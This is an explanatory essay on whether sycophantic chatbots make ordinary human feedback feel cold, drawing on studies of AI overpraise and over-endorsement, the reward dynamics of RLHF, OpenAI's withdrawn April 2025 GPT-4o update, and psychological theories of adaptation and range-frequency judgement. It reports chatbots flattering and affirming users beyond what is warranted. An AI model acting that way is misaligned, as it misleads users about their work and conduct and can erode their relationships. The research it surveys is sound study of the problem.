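# Can conversational AI change its users' sense of what counts as ordinary?

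## What it would mean for a chatbot to change what feels ordinary

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, programs that converse in everyday language, for work and increasingly for comfort and advice. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. Chatbots tend to praise more freely than people do. Someone who gets a lot of feedback in that tone might come to treat it as normal, and might then find ordinary human kindness underwhelming. No single experiment has tested this whole idea, but decades of research on judgement and recent trials with chatbot users provide evidence on parts of it.

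Suppose a user who writes reports for a living pastes a draft into a chatbot, which calls it "brilliant". The next morning a colleague reads the same draft and says "good, but fix section two". A year earlier she would have heard a compliment and a small request, but now the remark feels cold. The colleague speaks as he always did, so her sense of what ordinary feedback sounds like may have changed.

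One possible explanation is that she believed the chatbot when it told her this draft was brilliant, and her colleague has just given her bad news about it. That could happen without any change in what feels ordinary to her. Such a change would also affect how she reacts to feedback on drafts the chatbot never saw, so a good test has to use those.

### Words, feelings and expectations

Suppose the coldness does show up there. It could still mean any of three things.

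Her words may have changed. If the chatbot says "brilliant" about most of what she shows it, "good" comes to mean something like "passable". She would then give her colleague's remark a lower score on a questionnaire without minding it any more than she used to. This is a label shift, in which people use words or rating scales differently while feeling the same. *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects* (Bless and Schwarz, 2010) describes how a rating can change while the impression behind it stays the same. Someone rates the weather in Hawaii and then the weather in the American Midwest. A 3 comes to mind for the Midwest, but the person suspects that thinking about Hawaii has lowered the number and writes 5 instead. The sign of a label shift is that scores change while everything that doesn't depend on the labels stays the same, such as whether she still brings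 her drafts to this colleague.

Or her feelings may have changed, and the remark now hurts. To show this, a researcher would have people with different histories of chatbot use hear the same remark from the same person, then look for disappointment in something other than a worded scale, such as their mood an hour later or whether they avoid the speaker. A lower score on the scale would not be enough evidence, because a label shift also lowers the score.

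Her expectations of other people may also have changed, and researchers can measure those expectations before she talks to anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with 592 participants. Each described a personal problem, discussed it with either an affirming or a neutral chatbot, and then predicted how a conversation about it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood than those who had used the neutral one. The experiment did not include the conversations themselves, so it doesn't show how they would have felt.

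An "expectation" can be a forecast or a standard. Ibrahim and colleagues measured a forecast, but users of companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, tend to describe a standard. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on such chatbots, wrote that the chatbot had "made it harder for real people to meet my expectations". A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, treated the chatbot Grok as the perfect model and human beings as the imperfect ones. A user who forecasts a cold reception may be pleasantly surprised by "good, but fix section two", while a user with a raised standard will be disappointed by the same comment. These accounts come from people who sought out a companion, and there is no comparison group, so they can show that some users notice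 such a change in themselves but not how common it is.

### The four links

For the colleague's remark to feel colder because of the chatbot, four things have to be true.

1. The chatbot's affective register is higher than that of the people around the user. Affective register means the usual level of emotion in someone's language: how warm, enthusiastic or full of praise it is. If the chatbot talked like the colleague, there would be nothing to get used to.
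2. The chatbot's messages enter the comparison set that the user applies to people, meaning the remembered or present examples against which she judges a new one. They might not. Few people think less of a shop assistant for being less cheerful than an advertisement.
3. The user feels the shift, so that it is more than a label shift.
4. The shift outlasts the conversation and reaches her daily life.

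The whole chain fails if any link fails, and evidence for the last link doesn't establish the earlier ones. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased time spent socialising. But 84.4% of participants named productivity as their most frequent use, and their own accounts suggest this happened because, without the chatbot, they asked other people for help. Asking for help doesn't require any change in how much warmth people consider normal.

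A similar caution applies to the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, which come closer to testing the hypothesis than most. The researchers gave their chatbots identical instructions on tone and style and varied only how each one responded to the user's views. Their results therefore concern affirmation, which is one part of a warm register, and don't show what enthusiasm or tenderness would do without it.

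### Reference points, contrast, assimilation and habituation

A reference point is the level a person treats as neutral. Things above it seem good and things below it seem bad. For example, fifteen degrees feels mild after a week of frost but chilly after a heatwave.

Contrast is a shift of judgement away from the comparison set. A teacher who has just read an outstanding essay marks the next one lower than she otherwise would. Assimilation is a shift towards the comparison set, as when a researcher at a famous institute looks more impressive because of their colleagues. Bless and Schwarz point out that assimilation easily turns into contrast, since the same researcher looks less impressive once somebody compares them with a Nobel laureate at the institute.

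Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus as it is repeated. A new tenant hears the fridge humming all through the first night but has stopped noticing it by the end of the week. Similarly, the chatbot's fiftieth "brilliant" gives less of a lift than its first, but that alone doesn't mean the user will respond differently to the colleague. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to the setting in which it developed. A user could therefore stop noticing the chatbot's praise and still respond to praise in the office as before.

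The hypothesis requires contrast, but the same exposure can just as well produce assimilation. Bless and Schwarz give a political example. When people are reminded of the scandal-ridden Richard Nixon, they rate politicians in general as less trustworthy but Newt Gingrich, another politician, as *more* trustworthy. Because Nixon is a politician, people include him in their picture of the group, which lowers their rating of it. Gingrich is a different person, so they compare him with Nixon, who makes him look better. The effect of what comes to mind depends on whether people use it to form their picture of the thing they are judging or to set the standard they judge it against.

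A chatbot could play the role that Nixon played. If a user is asked how supportive the feedback on her work is these days, she may include the chatbot's praise and give a higher answer than she would have a year ago. If she is asked about her colleague's feedback, she may compare it with the chatbot's and give a lower answer. But she could also rate the colleague higher, since the tone of "good, but fix section two" is ambiguous and she may hear it as encouraging when the chatbot's encouraging words are fresh in her mind. She may also dismiss the chatbot as irrelevant, and then her answers won't change. If half the participants in a trial shifted each way, the average change would be about zero, which would look the same as no effect.

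### Why chatbots lean towards warmth

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the relevant stage of training, in which developers have the model respond to a prompt, score each response with a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores partly reflect whether users like a response. In the common version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to produce replies that the second model predicts people will prefer.

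In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed mathematically how training can amplify a modest preference. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to affirm or flatter the user more than is warranted. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how hard the developers push for reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model flatters in 30% of its replies and every flattering reply earns one point more than every plain one. Training raises the share of flattery to about 54% at β = 1 and about 76% at β = 2, with the raters' tastes unchanged. Shapira and colleagues were writing about agreement with false beliefs, but their central theorem holds for any measurable feature of a reply, including praise. If plain replies scored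 higher, the same training would make flattery rarer.

OpenAI had a public failure of this sort in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had sensed that something was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and the company went ahead. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The inattention to change over time matters most for the draft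 and the colleague, because a thumbs-up records only how one reply felt when it arrived and can't show how a colleague sounds to the user a year later.

Human raters tend to prefer agreeable replies, but a liking for flattery doesn't fully explain this. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices between replies. In one, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found other pressures toward agreement. When they trained a small model against automated graders, grading rules that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy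 produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 points more often than rules that played those values down. Placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average across 14 models.

These figures measure agreement, and a rater might well prefer a warm tone whatever the verdict. There is better evidence that people like affirmation when they ask for advice themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. The affirming one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say it had understood them best.

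### How to read the trials

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,364 participants to talk to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Simply comparing heavy and light users would mislead, because lonely people may both use chatbots more and enjoy their friends less. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly across the groups, on average.

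Preregistration means that researchers publish their design and planned analysis before they see the outcomes, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* that it does not fix a poor plan. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction with real-world social interactions as an exploratory measure rather than one of their main tests, so the drop they found in it needs replication more than a main result would.

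That drop was from 5.70 with the neutral chatbot to 5.51 with the affirming one, on a 7-point scale. To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. This gives the standardised effect size d, which here is 0.20. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the customary benchmarks of 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large, and warns that they are arbitrary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.20 means that a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the affirming group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Nobody would notice a difference this small in a single friend, though it could still matter across millions of users.

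A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well, if the assumptions of the analysis hold. Over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes the method, not any single interval. Researchers call a result statistically significant when the interval excludes zero, but a significant effect may still be small or unimportant, and a non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect.

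Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, and the comparison hypothesis proposes such a step. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that 41% of the drop in satisfaction ran through a narrower gap between how well participants felt the chatbot understood them and how well they felt other people did (−0.079 points, 95% confidence interval −0.135 to −0.029). That fits the idea that participants compared the chatbot with their friends, but the evidence for this route is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains that researchers can randomise the treatment but usually cannot randomise the intermediate step. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned the affirming chatbot, but not how well understood participants felt by their friends. A quarrel at home during those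 three weeks could have lowered both that feeling and a participant's satisfaction with company.

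## How far chatbot praise and warmth exceed what people give

The first link, a gap in warmth between chatbots and the people around the user, is hard to measure because "warm" covers several kinds of behaviour that don't always occur together.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she sent her manager an angry email. "You were right to send it" is agreement. "It makes sense that you were upset" is emotional validation, which acknowledges the feeling without judging the email. "You made your case brilliantly" is praise, a positive evaluation of her or of something she did. "Happy to help! Let's work out what to do next" is merely cheerful. A reply can do any of these without the others. For example, "Your email was superbly written, and you should apologise for it" praises her writing but implies she was wrong to send it.

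Findings about validation are only a rough guide to praise. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an existing measure of sycophancy, which detects validation and acceptance of the user's framing, could identify replies that human annotators considered excessive in their praise. Given one such reply and one ordinary reply, it ranked the pair correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A measure they built specifically for praise was correct about 92% of the time. A remark like "good, but fix section two" is about quality, so praise is the closest comparison.

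### Measuring excess praise

Some compliments are deserved, so Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure, SyPr, takes the difference between its estimates of how much praise a reply contains and how much the situation warranted.

For the first estimate, an AI model checks each sentence of the reply for praise of the person ("you're brilliant"), the process ("you thought this through carefully") or the outcome ("that's a strong argument"), and rates the intensity of any praise from 0 to 1. "That's correct" scores near 0. The observed praise, P, is the sum of the intensities for one type of praise.

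The second estimate needs two numbers between 0 and 1: V, the quality of what the user contributed, and E, the quality one would expect from that user. Warranted praise is then

W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Warranted praise rises as people do better than expected, and levels off at α. Vennemeyer and colleagues set the constants by fitting them to human judgements about which replies overpraised.

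The excess is P − W, or zero if the reply contained less praise than the situation warranted. SyPr is the weighted sum of the excess across the three types of praise.

Suppose the draft report from the previous section has quality V = 0.6, and the chatbot calls it "brilliant", which we can score as outcome praise of intensity 0.9. With made-up constants α = 2, β₀ = −2 and β₁ = 5, the praise the draft warrants depends on who wrote it. A professional report writer with E = 0.7 has done slightly worse than expected, so her draft warrants 2 × σ(−2.5), or about 0.15, and the excess is 0.75. If the writer is a fifteen-year-old with E = 0.2, he has done much better than expected. His draft warrants 2 × σ(0) = 1, so "brilliant" isn't excessive.

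Vennemeyer and colleagues built 13,200 test cases by pairing statements with invented users, who ranged from a five-year-old to professors. The statements were moral reasoning, profound-sounding nonsense such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", or answers to questions in maths, chemistry and economics. In half the cases the user also asked "What do you think?"

| Model | Excessive praise, all replies | Statement alone | With "What do you think?" |
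|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

Asking for an opinion raised the rate for every model, most of all for GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Someone who pastes in a draft and asks what the chatbot thinks is therefore in the more flattering condition. GPT-5.4's overall rate of 15.1% may be too high. The two conditions are the same size, and their average matches the overall rate for the other three models, but for GPT-5.4 they average about 11%. The ranking of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet is therefore unreliable.

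Overpraise varies much more between topics than between those two models. Sonnet overpraised in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning, 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek 67.7%. An answer in chemistry is right or wrong, which leaves little room for calling it nuanced. Compliments about insight were the most likely to go too far, as when models called ordinary remarks original or sophisticated. Praise for getting something done was much more likely to be deserved.

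Praise also varied little with merit. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the cases into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. Between the lowest group and the highest, warranted praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12, about two-hundredfold, while GPT-5.4's actual praise rose from 0.43 to 1.87, a little over fourfold. The shortfall at the top is weak evidence that the model underpraises excellent work, because SyPr gives a score of zero whenever warranted praise exceeds actual praise, by any margin, and so the fitting does little to fix the top of the scale. The low end is more informative, since contributions that warranted almost no praise still received some. This suggests that a chatbot's tone differs from a frank colleague's mainly when the work is weak and the colleague would have said so.

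### How far to trust the annotations

SyPr depends on human judgements about when praise goes too far. Two of its authors labelled 1,000 replies and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two schoolteachers, each with over thirty years in the classroom, then judged replies given only a definition of praise. Their kappa was 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the authors. Against the teachers' labels, SyPr ranked pairs of replies correctly 84% of the time instead of 92%. People can recognise excessive praise, but they disagree about where it begins. Vennemeyer and colleagues offer adjustable constants because they don't think a universal threshold exists.

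The size of the gap between topics depends on the measure. By SyPr, Sonnet overpraised about 140 times as often on moral reasoning as on chemistry. By the authors' own labels on a smaller set of replies, its rates were 29.6% on moral reasoning and 5.7% on chemistry, a ratio of about five. For GPT-5.4, the labels gave 49.6% and 1.0%. Both models still show the gap under these labels, but SyPr's 0.3% for Sonnet on chemistry is probably too low.

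A more basic problem for the first link is that SyPr compares a chatbot's praise with what the user deserved, while testing the hypothesis requires a comparison with what people actually say. People overpraise too, as dinner guests often do with the food. If colleagues gave undeserved compliments on a third of the moral opinions they heard, Sonnet's praise would be ordinary. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't score any human replies, so their results can't show whether chatbots overpraise more than people do.

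### Comparing chatbots with people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, though they measured approval rather than praise. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. Among the replies that took a clear side, they calculated the share that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

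Cheng and colleagues write that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and the figure became well known as journalists repeated it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* has "49 percent more likely". The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* uses the same wording in its text but gives percentage points in a chart caption.

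A table in the study's 2025 preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the rates behind the advice result and shows that the caption is right. Human replies endorsed the user 39.1% of the time, while the models did so 87.4% of the time on average, with a range of 77.2% to 94.3%. The difference is 48 percentage points, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. A literal reading of "49% more often" would put the models at about 58%.

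The 49 seems to be an average of three results that aren't comparable. The first is the 48-point gap on advice. The second is 51%, the models' average rate of siding with the poster on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts on which the forum had found the poster in the wrong, so the human rate is automatically zero. The third is 47%, the models' rate of endorsing statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, and it has no human rate to subtract. Only the advice result compares chatbots and people on questions that the researchers hadn't chosen based on how people judged them.

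For that result, Cheng and colleagues set aside replies that took no clear side, because their annotators couldn't reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. This removed between 57% and 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. But users read the neutral replies too. When every reply is counted, people explicitly endorsed the user about 12% of the time, GPT-4o about 19% and GPT-5 about 39%. Two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and a version of Qwen, were no more approving than people. Most of the models still approved more often than people did, but the size of the gap depends a lot on whether neutral replies are counted.

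All but 39 of the 3,027 human answers were Reddit comments, mostly the top-voted ones, and the rest came from professional advice columnists. Strangers competing for votes have less to lose by being blunt than friends who will see the person again, so friends seem likely to endorse more often than Reddit commenters do. If so, the gap between a chatbot and the user's own circle, which is presumably where her reference point comes from, is smaller than 48 points.

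These rates describe chatbots that have not been told to flatter. That matters for interpreting experiments, which often compare a chatbot told to affirm people with one told not to. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to approve or to disapprove of their behaviour. Compared with those who had the disapproving version, people who had the approving one ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right, on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends. The researchers then fed the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, and both endorsed users at rates close to those of the approving version. In this setting, at least, the "sycophantic" condition is roughly what people get in ordinary use, unlike the disapproving one.

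Warmth of style made much less difference. In another of their experiments, 804 people read a written reply to a conflict that either approved or disapproved, in a friendly or machine-like style. Approval changed how right people felt and how willing they were to apologise, but friendliness changed neither. Participants didn't judge another person's kindness afterwards, so a warm style could still shift what sounds ordinary. But one can't assume that warmth has the same effects as approval just because the two usually occur together.

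### How developers have moved the register

Developers can adjust a chatbot's register, sometimes within days. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update four days after releasing it, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them adjust the chatbot's personality. Experts told Fortune (2025) that small interventions might help, but that a full solution to sycophancy would need deeper changes to training.

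When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, users went back to a model that was already very approving. Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024, well before the update, and it endorsed users in 91.3% of the advice replies that took a side. The public noticed a further increase in April.

The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers deliberately trained a model to flatter users after people reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities. Similarly, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o, and the company made it warmer.

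On the advice questions, though, GPT-5 endorsed users in 90.9% of the replies that took a side, almost exactly GPT-4o's rate, and it took sides about twice as often. It explicitly endorsed fewer of the statements about harmful acts, about 4% of all those it answered, compared with about 15% for GPT-4o. A user who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would have received at least as much approval for her everyday decisions, so the coldness that people complained about was probably a matter of style, perhaps fewer compliments or less chattiness.

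Those complaints are also weak evidence for the wider hypothesis. People who had talked to GPT-4o for months found its successor cold, as one would expect if they had come to treat GPT-4o's tone as neutral. But they were comparing two chatbots, so their complaints don't show whether colleagues had also come to seem cold to them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both instruct their models not to flatter users, in the documents that set out how the models should behave (OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution). These instructions have not eliminated flattery. By human labels, GPT-5.4 overpraised about half of the moral reasoning it was given and Sonnet 4.6 about 30%. Both companies have since released newer models, so these rates are somewhat dated.

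### What a given user meets

Excess praise depends so heavily on the topic that the number of hours someone spends with a chatbot is a poor measure of how much of it they hear. At Sonnet's SyPr rates, a person who sends ninety messages a week about chemistry and ten about moral questions would get four or five overpraising replies. A person who sends ten about chemistry and ninety about moral questions would get about thirty-eight. Real conversations are messier, and feedback on a draft falls somewhere between the two topics, probably nearer to moral questions because there is no answer key.

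Programming probably resembles chemistry, because code either runs or doesn't, though neither research team tested it. Someone who mostly codes may therefore get little excess praise from a chatbot, but she will still get plenty of mild praise. On the questions with right answers, more than half of GPT-5.4's and Sonnet's replies contained some praise, much of it presumably no stronger than "that's correct". Colleagues often say such things too, so hearing them from a chatbot gives her little reason to find her colleagues cold.

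People who use companion chatbots are at the other extreme. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 30,000 conversations that users of Replika, Character.AI and similar services had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, and found the chatbots consistently affirming. People choose which conversations to post, and the software has changed a great deal since, so this is weak evidence about a typical conversation with a companion chatbot today.

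Chatbots may be more sycophantic in long conversations than any of these figures suggest. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested short exchanges, and Cheng and colleagues compared single chatbot replies with human advice. Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to grow the longer someone interacts with a model. If so, people who talk to a chatbot at length about matters with no right answer have the most sycophancy to get used to, and they are also the most likely to bring the same matters to a friend.

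## How past experience sets the neutral point

If a chatbot's extra praise raises the level the user treats as neutral, the colleague's remark can sound colder. Psychologists have studied how experience sets such levels since the 1930s, mostly using simpler things than praise, such as lifted weights, patches of colour and squares of different sizes. Their theories are precise enough to use for calculations. If the user judges chatbots and people by the same standard, the main theories all predict that strong praise from a chatbot makes ordinary praise seem weaker, but they differ on whether she ends up happier overall.

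### Helson's adaptation level

Harry Helson, an American psychologist, devised adaptation-level theory to explain how colours look under different lights. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) recounts how psychologists and later economists took it up for other purposes. In Helson's theory, everything relevant to a judgement combines into a single reference point, the adaptation level. Stimuli above this level seem heavy, bright or pleasant, and those below it seem light, dim or unpleasant, more so the further they are from it.

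Focal stimuli are the ones a person is judging, such as the colleague's remark. Background stimuli are the others present at the time, such as the tone of everyone else in the meeting. Residual stimuli are remembered ones, here the comparable remarks the user has heard before, possibly including the chatbot's.

*Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) describes an example of how residual stimuli affect judgment. In 1963, Rethlingshafer and Hinckley asked people at what age an adult is neither young nor old. The average answer was 36 among children of about ten, 41 among college students, and 49 among people in their seventies. A weighted average of the participants' own ages and the ages used in the experiment fitted these answers.

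Helson calculated the level as a weighted geometric mean:

AL = F^f × B^b × P^p

F, B and P are the typical intensities of the focal, background and past stimuli, and f, b and p are their weights, which add up to one. Combining the intensities this way is the same as averaging their logarithms, which suits sensations that depend on ratios, where going from one kilogram to two feels about the same as going from two to four. Later versions of the theory often use the plain mean.

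Suppose people have praised the user five times, and the remarks felt warm to degrees of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Because these numbers already measure feeling, we can use their plain mean, 4, as the neutral point. If the colleague's "good, but fix section two" is a 5, it is 1 above neutral. A chatbot then adds five remarks of 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9. The mean of all ten is 6.3, so the colleague's remark, still a 5, is now 1.3 below neutral.

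This calculation gives every remark the same weight, but she might discount the chatbot's praise because it comes from a machine. The chatbot's remarks average 8.6 and the human ones average 4, so her neutral point is 4 + 4.6s, where s is the chatbot's share of the total weight. If s is 10%, her neutral point is about 4.5 and the colleague's remark still sounds mildly warm. The remark falls below neutral once s passes about 22%.

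### The hedonic treadmill

In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied Helson's theory to happiness. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) explains their proposal that events above the adaptation level bring pleasure and events below it bring pain. Each event then enters the average, so a run of good events raises the level until the same events feel neutral. Anyone who wants to stay pleased therefore constantly needs new and better ones. Brickman and Campbell called this the hedonic treadmill. They concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", because remembering the bad times keeps the neutral point low.

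The chatbot's own praise would lose its effect in the same way. A remark rated 9 would be 5 points above the earlier neutral point of 4, but only 2.7 above the new one of 6.3. If the user stopped talking to people altogether, the neutral point would drift towards 8.6, and the chatbot's average remark would feel neutral.

Brickman and Campbell thought that people also compare an experience with what happens to others and with other parts of their lives. If so, a chatbot's praise for a user's reports could change how warm her family seems to her, even though her family never comments on them.

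The evidence is mostly against the strong form of the treadmill, in which everyone always returns to neutral. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006) proposes five revisions to it, including that people's usual level of happiness is not neutral and depends partly on temperament. Luhmann and Intelisano report that in studies lasting many years, about 20% of people had significant and lasting rises or falls in life satisfaction. But these findings concern happiness with life as a whole. Someone's general happiness could change permanently while she still judged each remark against the others she had heard, and the colleague example requires only that she judge remarks this way.

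Frederick and Loewenstein raised a more relevant objection when they revised Helson's theory in 1999. They proposed that the pleasure someone gets from an event is c + f(X − AL), where X is the event's value, AL is the adaptation level, f is a rising S-shaped curve, and c is how good that kind of event is regardless of what came before. Luhmann and Intelisano give starting a new romance as an example of an event with a high c. A friend's kindness might be another, in which case it could fall below the adaptation level and still feel good, though less good than it used to.

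### Parducci's range and rank

Allen Parducci, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, kept Helson's idea that past and present stimuli jointly form the context for a judgement. But he thought people retain more of that context than its average. In range-frequency theory, a judgement depends on how far up the range an item lies and on how many of the other items it beats. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, gives the formula as

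J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgement, from 0 for the worst item in the set to 1 for the best, with 0.5 as neutral.

R is the range value, which is an item's distance above the lowest item as a proportion of the distance from lowest to highest. It equals (S − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where S is the item's value.

F is the frequency value, which depends only on an item's rank. If the items are ranked from 1 (lowest) to N (highest), F is (rank − 1) / (N − 1).

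The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the range counts compared with rank. In experiments on simple physical judgements, w is often near 0.5.

Before the chatbot, the colleague's remark, a 5, lies three quarters of the way from 2 to 6, so R is 0.75. It is the fourth lowest of five, so F is 3/4, and J is also 0.75. After the chatbot, the range runs from 2 to 9, so R falls to 3/7, or 0.43. The remark is now the fourth lowest of ten, so F falls to 3/9, or 0.33. With w = 0.5, J is 0.38. On a seven-point scale on which 1 means J = 0 and 7 means J = 1, her rating of the remark would drop from 5.5 to 3.3.

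The same calculation for every remark, with tied remarks sharing their average rank, gives the following:

| Remark | Distance from adaptation level, before | After | Range-frequency judgement, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 2 | −2 | −4.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Person, 3 | −1 | −3.3 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Person, 4 | 0 | −2.3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Person, 5 | +1 | −1.3 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Person, 6 | +2 | −0.3 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
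| Chatbot, 8 (twice) | | +1.7 | | 0.73 |
| Chatbot, 9 (three times) | | +2.7 | | 0.94 |
| Average of the five human remarks | 0 | −2.3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average of all remarks | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Both theories predict lower ratings for the human remarks, but by different amounts. Under adaptation-level theory, every rating falls by the same 2.3 points. Under range-frequency theory, the coldest remark's rating stays the same because it was already the worst she had heard, while the warmest remark's rating falls from the best possible score to about neutral. If Parducci's range-frequency theory is right, a chatbot lowers the user's rating of praise from her kindest friends the most.

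The bottom row matters more for her happiness. Under range-frequency theory, her average over all ten remarks rises from 0.50 to about 0.56, while her average over the human ones falls from 0.50 to about 0.25. She would be more pleased with her feedback overall but less pleased with the people who give her some of it. If researchers asked her only about feedback in general, they would conclude that the chatbot had done her good.

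### Why the average can change

Under adaptation-level theory, the average in the bottom row can't change. If neutral is the mean of everything she hears, the distances above and below it always cancel out. However warm the chatbot is, her total pleasure in its remarks equals her total disappointment in people's remarks. In the table, the chatbot's remarks are 11.5 points above neutral in total, and the human ones are 11.5 points below.

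In range-frequency theory they need not cancel, and the reason lies in the range value. Ranks always average 0.5, since for every remark near the top of the order there is one near the bottom. But positions in the range average more than 0.5 when most items lie near the top. Parducci derives the overall average as

average J = 0.5 + w × (mean − midpoint) / range

where the midpoint is halfway between the lowest and highest items. For the ten remarks that is 0.5 + 0.5 × (6.3 − 5.5) / 7, or about 0.56. What raises the average is the skew of the set, meaning its lopsidedness. A set with many high items and a few low ones is negatively skewed and gives a high average. A set with many low items and a few high ones is positively skewed and gives a low one.

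So it matters how often the user hears the chatbot's strongest praise. Suppose she heard only one such remark, a 9, along with the five from people. The range would stretch to 9, but most of what she heard would lie in its lower half. Her overall average would fall from 0.50 to 0.45, and her average for the human remarks from 0.50 to 0.34. This second fall is well over half of what all five chatbot remarks would cause. Adaptation-level theory predicts a milder effect, because one 9 moves the mean only from 4 to 4.8, and the colleague's 5 stays just above neutral.

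Parducci thought people overlook the harm in stretching the range. He built a computer game in which players choose outcomes and the formula determines their happiness, and players regularly got worse with practice. He suggests that a new high brings pleasure at once but only later makes lesser outcomes less satisfying. A user who picks the most flattering of several chatbots is in a similar position, because she enjoys the praise right away and doesn't compare the chatbot with her colleague until later.

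### Experiments on skew

Helson's theory puts the neutral point at the mean, but in 1960 Parducci, Calfee and Marshall found that it did not lie there. Smith, Diener and Wedell, in *Intrapersonal and Social Comparison Determinants of Happiness*, report that it was a compromise between the midpoint of the range and the median, the value with half the items on either side. This suggested the two parts of the range-frequency formula. In the ten-remark example, the midpoint is 5.5, the median is 7 and the mean is 6.3, so the two theories put neutral in roughly the same place. Telling them apart requires sets with the same mean that differ in their range or in how their items rank.

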